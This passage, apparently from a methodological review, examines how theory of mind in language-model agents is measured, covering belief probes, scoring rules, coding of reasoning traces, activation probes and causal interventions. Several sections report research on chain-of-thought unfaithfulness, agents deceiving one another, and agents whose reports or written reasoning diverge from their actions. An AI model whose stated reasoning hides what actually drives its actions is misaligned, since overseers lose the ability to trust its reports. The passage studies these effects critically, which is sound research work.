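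The high scores for time of change are less impressive because the model that wrote the conversations was told to mark each change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "Wait". A reader can therefore find the right turn without following the belief. All six models tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these results don't show whether current models still have the problem.

### Fixed and open answers

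The form of the answer also affects the score. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, wrote several questions about each piece of information in 256 group conversations. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads everything and then has to answer questions in these formats:

- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (in its own words)
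- The same question, with a choice between "a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know the breed"
- Who knows the breed? (a list of names)
- Does David know the breed? (yes or no, for each person)

All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke, but some are easier than others. A model that guesses on the two-option version will be right half the time, and the question also suggests that Kailey might not know, which the model may not have considered. Lists get no partial marks, so a model that judges each of five people correctly 95% of the time, independently, will get only about 77% of its lists right. Questions that the model answers in its own words don't hint at the answer, but the responses are hard to mark. Kim and colleagues used software that measures whether a response is closer in meaning to the right statement or the wrong one. It sometimes rated nonsense as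 closer to the right one, so they also checked the overlap in wording.

Lukas Frei repeated the test with newer models in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, using 174 of the 870 sets of questions. On the strictest score, which requires every answer in a set to be right, GPT-4 had scored 12.3% in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. People scored 87.5%. The models did much better on two-option questions than on questions that asked for a list, while the human scores were nearly the same across formats. Frei takes this as a sign that people build one stable picture of a conversation and answer every question from it.

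The human score of 87.5% is imprecise and hard to compare directly with the models' scores. It comes from computer science students who answered 32 sets in 2023 and got 28 right, which gives a margin of error from about 72% to 95%. The students answered only three questions per set, skipping the yes-or-no questions that count towards the models' strict score and give a model more chances to make a mistake. Frei also used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to mark answers instead of the original software. The 20-point gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but these differences may account for some of it.

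The individual errors are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing a story that another speaker had told before Nathaniel joined. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left Cash off a list, although Cash had heard the relevant remarks. A third error was probably in the benchmark itself. Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, says she is *back*, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that Collin thinks she does, which is reasonable if Collin has mistaken her for Elena.

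Where the model's provider reveals the probability of each possible next word, a researcher can read a belief from these probabilities instead of asking for a number. *Belief Cascades* is an example of this approach. In full, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) offers agents in a simulated social network seven options from A ("strongly disagree") to G ("strongly agree"). The agents rate their own opinions, but the method would work equally well for someone else's. If the options count from *k* = 0 to 6 and *p*_k is the probability of each letter, the belief is

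*b* = (1/6) Σ *k* *p*_k

An agent that is certain of "neutral" gets *b* = 0.5, and so does an agent that assigns 50% each to "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", though the two would behave very differently. The full set of probabilities is therefore worth keeping, and this study's software stores it.

### One belief or the whole picture

All of these questions identify the belief that matters. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by giving models a short story and asking them to write out every relevant fact and everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate test, models received a finished list of beliefs and labelled each one, for example as true or false, and as private, shared or public.

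For the written-out beliefs, precision is the share of a model's statements that match the answer key, and recall is the share of the key that the model covered. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). In one published example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that Xiao Li occupies. The model writes six statements that all match the key but cover only five of the six statements in it, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.83, and its F1 is 0.91. It missed that the two are colleagues, which is a fact about the story and not a belief of either character. About a third of the key consists of such facts.

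Gemma-3 27B was the best model at writing out beliefs, with an average F1 of 57.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at labelling, with 86.0% of labels correct. Models did better on facts about the story than on characters' beliefs. Their labels were least accurate for who had access to a belief and whether the story stated or only implied it. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models follow the story but struggle to work out which parts of it each character knows about.

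The comparison between 57.7% and 86.0% overstates the difficulty of writing beliefs out, because the answer key is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the key for all 895 stories. On 21 other stories that people annotated by hand, Sonnet's statements had an F1 of 72.9% against theirs. F1 is the same whichever set of statements is used as the key, so a model that wrote exactly what those people would write might score about 73% against Sonnet's key. GPT-5, which judges whether two statements match, agreed with people 72% of the time. Sonnet's labels are more reliable, matching 93.6% of the human ones. The pattern across types of belief is more trustworthy than the overall F1, and small differences between models mean little.

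Researchers can also disagree about which beliefs in a story are worth listing. If a task has strict rules for who sees what, they can define the complete set of beliefs in advance, as Yin and colleagues did for their calendars.

### Scoring "does not know"

The answer "does not know" can be a claim about Kailey, which is correct in her case. It can also be an abstention, where the tested agent doesn't know what Kailey believes, for instance because it can't tell whether she was in the room. An answer format that offers only "unknown" doesn't distinguish the two.

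How abstentions are scored can move a result from above chance to below it. At the start of Karpov's games, innocent players answered "Unknown" to 74.9% of the questions about roles, which was sensible because they had almost no evidence. When they did guess, they were right 47.6% of the time, slightly better than the 41.3% expected by chance. But they identified only 5.4% of the mafia members, far below the 33.3% expected by chance, because this score counts every "Unknown" as a miss.

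By round 2, the players had almost stopped abstaining, and the share of mafia members they identified had risen to 60.9%. Much of this increase came from guessing more often. The accuracy of their guesses rose only to 58.4%, and Karpov points out that the game also improves accuracy by revealing the roles of eliminated players. A researcher who allows "Unknown" should report how often the agent used it and how accurate its other answers were. Alternatively, the researcher can ask for probabilities, so that an uncertain agent can express doubt without refusing to answer.

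### The Brier score

The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of yes, and *o* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose that a player makes ten captures over several games of the chess variant, each time from an opponent with ten pieces, and that one of the captured pieces is royal. Three forecasters give the probability that each piece is royal before the player captures it:

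| Forecaster | For the royal piece | For each of the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.09 + 9 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.45 |
| Well informed | 0.7 | 0.05 | (0.09 + 9 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.011 |

The uniform guess spreads its probability equally over all the pieces and serves as the baseline. It is also well calibrated here, meaning that things to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The overconfident forecaster knows no more and scores five times worse. For a forecaster who always states *p* when the true frequency is *q*, the expected score is

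*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is unavoidable for someone who can't tell the pieces apart. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. This penalty is zero for the uniform guess and 0.36 for the overconfident forecaster.

### Confidence about the hidden royal piece

In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability of more than 0.5 of being royal, but only one of them was royal. Joshi ran the games in two batches, and the model was right about 0 of 22 such pieces in the first and 1 of 40 in the second. Its Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for the uniform guess, and the ratio was about 7 in both batches.

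Captured pieces are a biased sample, so these numbers may make the model look worse than it is. A piece gets captured partly because it is exposed, and Joshi notes that exposed pieces are less likely to be royal. The low score of the uniform guess reflects this. A forecaster who gave every captured piece a probability of zero would probably have scored better still, without knowing anything about the game. In principle, a model could be right about most of its confident guesses and still get 1 out of 62 here, if it mainly had the chance to capture the pieces it was wrong about.

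A second analysis avoids this bias by scoring every piece the model named on every turn, once the rules allowed the royal piece to change. The model's Brier score was still worse than the uniform guess's, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. These differences are about half as large as those at captures, but they are better evidence that the model was overconfident.

Most of the evidence comes from this one small model. For the other four configurations, Joshi reports only how often confident captures were correct:

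| Model | Correct confident captures | Rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer answers allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

The samples are too small to rank the models in the middle. A separate benchmark also ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst-calibrated of fifteen models, so it may be overconfident about everything. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of this model's excess Brier score at captures came from high-confidence predictions. This reply isn't convincing, because the score squares the error. A miss at 0.8 adds 0.64 and a miss at 0.2 adds only 0.04, so any overconfident forecaster's excess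 will come mostly from its most confident misses. The turn-by-turn results also show that the model did badly elsewhere.

The task may also have been close to impossible. The opponent was a fixed program that transferred royal status at nearly random times, and no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. The model was therefore overconfident, which is a fault in an agent whose stated confidence decides whether it may act alone, but this doesn't show that it missed an inference a better player would have made. The question also isn't strictly a test of theory of mind, because a player always knows which of its own pieces is royal.

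Joshi's games also include a win that did not depend on the model's stated belief. The model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% of holding the royal piece, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won.

The Mafia agents were also overconfident. Karpov reports a Brier score of 0.283 for their confidence in their own role guesses, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%. Their stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy below 80%. Guesses made with 60% to 79% confidence were right 46.0% of the time, and those made with 20% to 39% confidence were right 46.4% of the time. Only guesses made with at least 80% confidence did better, at 54.6%.

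### Knowing more than the answer reveals

A wrong answer to a belief probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Sobotka and colleagues compared three open models' answers with what a simple classifier could read from their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The classifier was more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's card. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

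The classifier might be solving the problem itself, since the researchers trained it on the correct answers. To check this, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw information in the prompt. This second classifier came close to the first only for the opponent's strategy, which a player can estimate by counting past moves. For the other facts in this check, the model must have worked out part of the answer. Even so, the model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can find.

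Researchers can't access the activations of most commercial models, but they can still compare an agent's reports with its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test based on the idea that a valid report contains everything the agent knows that is relevant to its decision. If the report is valid, a researcher who has it should learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's action.

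Suppose the agent that can tell its partner about a moved tool always reports a 50% chance that the partner doesn't know. If the partner was uninformed in 80% of the cases where the agent spoke up and 20% of those where it stayed silent, the agent's choices contain information that its reports leave out, and its true belief can't have been 50% every time. But an agent that knows nothing about its partner would pass this test, because its actions would be unrelated to what the partner knows. The test can show that a report leaves something out, but the researcher still needs an answer key to check whether the report is right.

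## Reading messages, notes and reasoning

A process trace can include an agent's actions, messages, notes and written reasoning, as well as its activations if the model is open. Unlike a belief probe, it doesn't add a question to the task.

The table uses the calendar example to rank these kinds of trace by how sure a reader can be that they affected the task.

| Kind of trace | What it could show | What it leaves open |
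|---|---|---|
| Actions and searches | A checks whether C has seen B's news | A may check everything out of habit |
| Messages | A tells C about B's change before C sets off | A may forward all news to everyone |
| Private notes | "C still thinks 14:00 is open" | A may never use the note |
| Written reasoning | A works out C's belief and then decides to write | Something else may have caused the decision |
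| Activations | The model has information about C's belief that it never puts into words | The model may not use this information |

Actions and messages take priority as evidence because other agents respond to them, but they reveal beliefs only indirectly. Messages are often the best compromise, because a researcher can compare them with the task log, which records what each person knew at each turn. The researcher can then check whether A's message told C something new, whether it arrived in time, and whether A avoided sending the same news to people who already had it. An agent that forwards everything would fail the last check.

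Different parts of a trace can also be inconsistent with each other. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict, scores what agents do, think and say separately. It reports that leading reasoning models tend to "overthink" and "undercommunicate". If A had this tendency, it might reason at length about what C doesn't know but never send the message.

### Coding a trace

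Coding a trace means sorting its parts into categories by rules that someone else could apply. Researchers should write the rules before they read the runs, or they will tend to find signs of theory of mind wherever an agent did well. For A, these signs could include mentioning what C has or hasn't heard, telling C something C doesn't know, and planning around where C will go. The rules should also list signs that A lacks theory of mind, such as assuming that C knows about B's change.

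*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) sorts reasoning into four levels. At the first, the model doesn't consider the other player. At the second, it considers the other player's behaviour; at the third, the other player's knowledge or thoughts; and at the fourth, what the other player thinks about the model's own thoughts. A separate mark records whether this reasoning fits the information in the prompt, because A could reason at length about C's beliefs and get them wrong. Each trace receives the highest level found anywhere in it, so one stray sentence can give a long trace a high level. Marking each belief-critical decision separately avoids this.

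Two people should code the same decisions independently and report how often they agreed before discussing them. Raw agreement can mislead when a sign is rare. If each rater finds it in 10% of decisions, they will agree 82% of the time even if they mark at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, raters who agree 90% of the time have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.44.

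A language model can replace one of the raters if researchers check it against people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports such a check on 48 logs of agents deceiving one another. Kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and the model, so the model was nearly as good as a second person. Agreement was much weaker in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), where GPT-4o's judgments of agents' reasoning about how to split a sum of money had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's. GPT-4o often based its judgments on the agent's final decision and accepted reasoning that people had marked as incoherent. Hiding the decision and the outcome from the judge would help, at least where the coding rules don't depend on them.

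A simple text search can also misread an agent's reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, compared poker agents' stated decisions with their actual moves. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agent had to state its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch rate was 0.7%. The reasoning often mentioned several possible moves, and the program had picked out the wrong one.

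Finally, the coded sample should include successful runs, which the *EnactToM* audit left out, so that researchers can check whether a behavior is more common in failed runs. If agents ignore a partner's knowledge in 30 of 40 failed runs and in 30 of 40 successful runs, that behavior doesn't explain the failures.

### Notes on poker opponents

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, applied a coding scheme to the notes of poker agents. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another. The agents could keep a file of notes between hands in half of the sessions, and they received strategy advice in half, which gives four conditions with five sessions each. Lin and Hou graded the notes on six levels:

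| Level | What the notes contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about an opponent | – |
| 1 | A frequency | He folds 30% of the time |
| 2 | A trait | He is aggressive |
| 3 | A conditional prediction | If he bets and then checks, he is probably weak |
| 4 | A plan based on a prediction | Raise more often, because he folds under pressure |
| 5 | The opponent's view of the agent | He knows I'm cautious, so he will believe my bluffs |

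Sessions with notes averaged level 3.0 with strategy advice and 2.8 without it. All ten sessions without notes scored 0, and Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the scores are based on notes and the researchers had forbidden the agents without memory to write any. Those agents may have had views about their opponents that the scale could not measure. Agents made simple bluffs in all four conditions, but the finding that only agents with notes bluffed *because* they expected a particular opponent to fold has the same problem, since the notes are the main evidence of what an agent expected.

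The agents without strategy advice were still told to "track opponents", so the notes were not entirely spontaneous either. The published levels are also inconsistent. A session's score is supposed to be the highest level reached. Every session with both notes and advice scored exactly 3, but Lin and Hou report that individual agents in those sessions often reached level 5. Only level 5 clearly involves an opponent's beliefs. Under the scheme in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, most notes at levels 1 to 4 would count as reasoning about behaviour.

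The grading was fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all 2,950 saved versions of the notes, and GPT-4o regraded 127 of them. The two models chose the same level 79.5% of the time and never differed by more than one level. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.81. A program that looked only for keywords reached 0.44 against Claude's grades. No person graded the notes, so both models could have misapplied the scale in the same way.

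Lin and Hou also checked the notes against actual play. Of 56 labels such as "aggressive", 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, about what guessing would give. Agents did use stronger language for opponents whose play was more unusual (correlation 0.36). The agents may have had little to learn about their opponents, since all three players were the same model. *TriEx* (2026) describes a better set-up for this check, where language models play poker against programs with known, fixed strategies. Researchers can then compare an agent's ranking of its opponents, for example by aggressiveness, with the true ranking.

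To test whether the notes influenced play, Lin and Hou compared the agent's play before and after it first labelled an opponent, in 43 cases. They combined changes in how often it raised, how much it bet and how often it folded to a raise into one measure. The average shift was 0.51, compared with 0.27 for agents without memory at arbitrary points in a session. But a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether differences lean consistently in one direction, gave *p* = 0.26, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about a quarter of the time if there were no real effect.

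The larger shift may also be due to timing. The first labels typically appeared within seven hands, which leaves few earlier hands to measure. If an agent always raises a quarter of the time and its 100 hands are split after hand 5, its raise rates before and after will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the hands are split after hand 50, the standard deviation is about 9 points. So if the arbitrary points fell later in the session than the first labels did, timing alone could double the shift. Matching each label to the same hand in a session without notes would remove this problem.

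### Tracing what teammates believe

Reading a trace for beliefs is itself a test of theory of mind, and it can be given to models. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025, revised for SIGDIAL 2026), Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave three models transcripts of six recorded conversations, 1,142 utterances in all, between two people working together to search a building. The searcher walks around looking for coloured boxes, while the director gives directions over an audio link from a map that is partly wrong. After each utterance, the models wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do.

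Two students did the same without video. They then repeated the work with video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen, and this second version served as the answer key. A language model compared the other traces with the key and sorted the differences into four types:

- A contradiction gives the searcher and the director opposite beliefs about the same thing.
- An omission leaves out a belief or goal that is in the key.
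- An unsupported belief is one that the key neither confirms nor rules out.
- A false belief is wrong according to the key, such as a green box where the key has a pink one.

These are the published counts, added up over the six conversations:

| Who wrote the trace | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 |
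| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 |
| Two students, no video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 |

Most comparisons between these rows are unreliable because the judge differed. Each model judged its own traces, and Claude judged the students'. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one conversation by hand and found that 88% of the errors flagged by o3-mini were real, compared with 79% for Gemma, 73% for Claude on its own traces and 52% for Claude on the students' traces. They checked only the differences that a judge had flagged, so the check doesn't show how many the judges missed. Gemma's single omission may mean that it recorded nearly everything, or that it missed other omissions when judging its own traces.

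Counting contradictions as errors is a more basic problem. If the director's map puts the green box in the wrong room, the director and the searcher hold opposite beliefs, and a test of theory of mind shouldn't penalize a trace that correctly records this. The answer key also has a weakness. The video shows only what the searcher saw, so the students had to infer what the searcher believed. They agreed on 100% of the entries, but only after settling their disagreements, so this figure doesn't show how hard the inference was.

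The most trustworthy result concerns unsupported beliefs. Claude judged both sets of traces and flagged 1,510 such beliefs in its own and 233 in the students', a gap too large for judging errors to explain easily. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may make up fewer beliefs, but a researcher who uses a model to code traces should still check specifically for them.

### Whether written reasoning explains the action

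A coder can classify A's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about why A acted. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges that influence. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

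This doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its answer, for instance when checking the answer at the end. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier work that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites evidence that a model can appear faithful while leaving key factors out of its reasoning.

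How much a model's written reasoning reveals about its decision seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to read a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. On easy factual questions, the classifiers could do this long before the text revealed the answer, which means that much of the reasoning came after the model had in effect decided. On hard science questions, the answer formed during the reasoning. The model backtracked in its text almost only in responses whose activations also showed a large change. If A can easily work out what C believes, its explanation may therefore reveal less about how it decided than it would in a hard case.

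An agent can also reason correctly and then ignore the result. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its chance of winning each poker hand, the chance it needed to justify a call, and a rule for choosing a move. In one hand, it estimated 42% against a required 16.7% and stated a rule under which it should raise. It called instead, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as the reason. The model broke its own rule 218 times, and in all but one case its choice was more cautious than the rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. So even when a trace shows A correctly working out what C believes, A may not act on that conclusion.

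*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) provides the closest look at reasoning about another player. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five simple programs, playing 50 games against each. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and read the probabilities it gave to each type of opponent and each move.

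| Opponent | Identified correctly | Best move, before reasoning | Best move, after reasoning | Belief settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% | 29% of the way through |
| Always cooperates | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% | 40% |
| Plays at random | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% | 67% |
| Cooperates until the model defects | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
| Copies the model's last move | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% | 88% |

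The probability of the best move changed greatly during the reasoning, so the reasoning contributed to the choice. The move typically settled only at the very end, after the belief about the opponent had settled, and changes in belief predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in belief. This is consistent with the belief guiding the move but doesn't prove it. The model also played well against the random program despite usually misidentifying it, because it tends to defect when unsure and defecting is the best move against that program.

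Reasoning made the model do worse against the program that copies its last move. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning and then rejected it. A coder who gives credit for any mention of the right belief would mark nearly all of these rounds as successes, so the coding rules should score the belief the agent ended with. Some of the changes were reasonable, however, because the model saw only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a program that copies moves looks just like one that always defects.

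### Reading beliefs from activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. (Unlike a belief probe, it doesn't ask the model anything.) Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used one to look for a character's beliefs. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the activations *x* of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. For each head, they then fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

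*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

gives the probability that Noor believes the statement. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted a second classifier for whether the statement is actually true, and tested both on stories that they had not used for fitting.

In Mistral-7B, a small open model, many heads could be used to predict whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Noor believes "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so the prediction requires both the statement and whether she saw the swap. A weighted sum of the two gets at most three of the four combinations right, so an accuracy above 80% suggests that the model had already combined them.

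Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by pushing the activations of the most informative heads towards "Noor believes it, but it is false". The table shows how this changed accuracy on questions about characters' beliefs.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

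Pushing in random directions had almost no effect on Mistral. Mistral's gain in the last column shows that it got better at telling the two versions of a story apart. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to treat characters as mistaken, which raises its score on one version and lowers it on the other.

Later work has extended these results. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a model that processes video also represent a character's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work suggesting that such representations become more reliable in larger models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to represent each interacting agent's beliefs separately. Replacing one agent's belief changed the network's predictions to fit the new belief.

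*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies some of the steps by which Llama-3-70B answers questions about characters' beliefs. In one example, a character fills a container with beer, a second character fills another with coffee, and the right answer to a question about the second character's belief is "coffee". The researchers ran the model on another story, where the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned, and copied activations from that run into the run on the first story. Copying from the later layers made the model answer "tea", but copying from certain middle layers made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle-layer activations evidently held a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which the model then followed in the original story, where that drink was beer. If a story states that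 one character can see the other, the model uses another pointer to update the observer's beliefs with the observed character's actions. This is strong evidence of a real procedure for tracking beliefs, though the experiments used short, uniform stories that the model already answered correctly.

Activations can also contain ideas that the written reasoning leaves out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tool that estimates from a model's activations which words it is preparing to write. In 70.6% of rounds, the tool found words about punishment or retaliation that never appeared in the written reasoning. The standard was generous, because a word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long text. These words also may not have affected the model's move.

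A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, because it is trained to find whatever predicts the label, whether or not later layers draw on it. A might have an accurate representation of C's belief and still choose a meeting time from the calendars alone. Sobotka and colleagues found a weak link between models' internal estimates of an opponent's strategy and their own play. In simple two-move games, changing a model's estimate shifted its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play.

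However, failing to change behaviour in this way doesn't prove that the information is unused. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), pushing activations along a direction taken from a probe changed none of 400 answers. This was a check on the method at the point where the model gives its answer, and a sound method should have worked there. The paper therefore treats the result as a failure of the method and draws no conclusion about what the model uses.

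## Testing whether beliefs change behaviour

Suppose A correctly says that C still expects to meet at 14:00, and then writes to C. A may forward all news out of habit, or it may have used the messages alone to decide whom to write to, without using its conclusion about C. In either case, A would have written to C even if it had been wrong about what C believed.

To find out, a researcher has to change the belief, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. In the notation of causal inference, do(*b*) means that the researcher sets the belief to *b* instead of waiting for it to arise. The effect of the belief is then

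P(A writes | do(A believes C hasn't heard)) − P(A writes | do(A believes C has heard))

If A writes in 90% of runs under both beliefs, the effect is zero, however accurate A's beliefs are.

### Five interventions

Researchers can't set a language model's beliefs directly, so they change what it reads. The table lists five ways to do this, ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence that beliefs guide behaviour.

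| Intervention | In the calendar example | If behaviour changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply others' evidence | List the messages that C received | A had trouble working out who knew what | Any problem lies in forming the belief or using it |
| Supply others' beliefs | Tell A that C thinks 14:00 is open | A can use a belief that it hadn't formed or considered | A already had the belief, or can't turn it into a better action |
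| Remove belief information | Delete A's notes about C | Something in the notes mattered | A didn't use the notes, or worked the belief out again |
| Supply a wrong belief | Tell A that C has heard about 14:00 | The content of the belief affects A's action | A ignores the belief, or has evidence against it |
| Change what the partner saw | Let B tell C as well as A | A responds to what C has seen without being told what C believes | A treats an informed C and an uninformed C alike |

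Yin and colleagues use the first two as controls. A model given the evidence still has to combine it, for instance by deciding which of two conflicting reports is out of date. A model given the other person's beliefs only has to decide what to do. In their household and scheduling tasks, supplying these beliefs helped some models much more than others. Both controls also draw the model's attention to the other person, so a gain may come partly from the reminder.

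Removal has the opposite problem, because deleting a belief also shortens the prompt and removes any other information stored with it. When Lin and Hou deleted poker agents' notes, for example, the agents lost their records of past play as well as their opinions of opponents.

A wrong belief is a better control because it changes the content of the prompt but keeps its length and layout. It has to imply a different action from the correct belief and be plausible. If A has read every message and knows that nobody told C, it should reject the claim that C has heard. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the same logic to written reasoning. It replaces one step with a contradictory one, runs the agent again from that point, and compares the final answers. The agent rewrites the later steps, so it can notice the contradiction and recover. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original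 step was irrelevant.

It is easier to change a belief without changing anything else in a system that stores beliefs separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicts an agent's destination from its path so far, its desires and its beliefs about which places are open. Halfway along the path, the researchers changed the belief about the agent's destination from "open" to "closed" and left the path and desires alone. The prediction moved away from that destination, as it should. A language model doesn't store beliefs separately, so a sentence added to change one belief can also change how the model interprets the rest of the prompt.

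Changing what the partner saw, as in the matched-pair example of the moved tool, is the strongest test because it covers every step from information access to action, and the researcher never mentions beliefs to the agent. *Beyond Sally-Anne* includes a similar comparison, in which two players have to choose the same word. Models coordinated best when both players had the same information. When one player knew something the other didn't, most models succeeded only about 20–30% of the time, usually because at least one player chose a word that made sense only from its own point of view. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed near 100% in both conditions.

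### Supplied beliefs in a game of persuasion

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, in a game that depends on what another player knows. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals' effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two particular facts would make the target choose the persuader's proposal, but learning everything would make it choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to know which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

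The first target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see the target's information and values in one condition but had to ask about them in the other.

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Target's knowledge and values shown |
|---|---|---|
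| o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People | 29% | 22% |

Each figure comes from about 200 games, and the researchers took 10% as the chance success rate. The increase from 6% to 65% shows that o3 could choose the right facts once it had information about its target. It did badly in the hidden condition because it asked too few questions and revealed too many facts. On average, it asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. But the researchers supplied the target's values as well as its knowledge, so the improvement isn't due to beliefs alone.

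People gained nothing from seeing the information, and o3 beat them easily in that condition. A supplied-belief control therefore shows only how much each player gains when it no longer has to find out the information, not how players rank in theory of mind.

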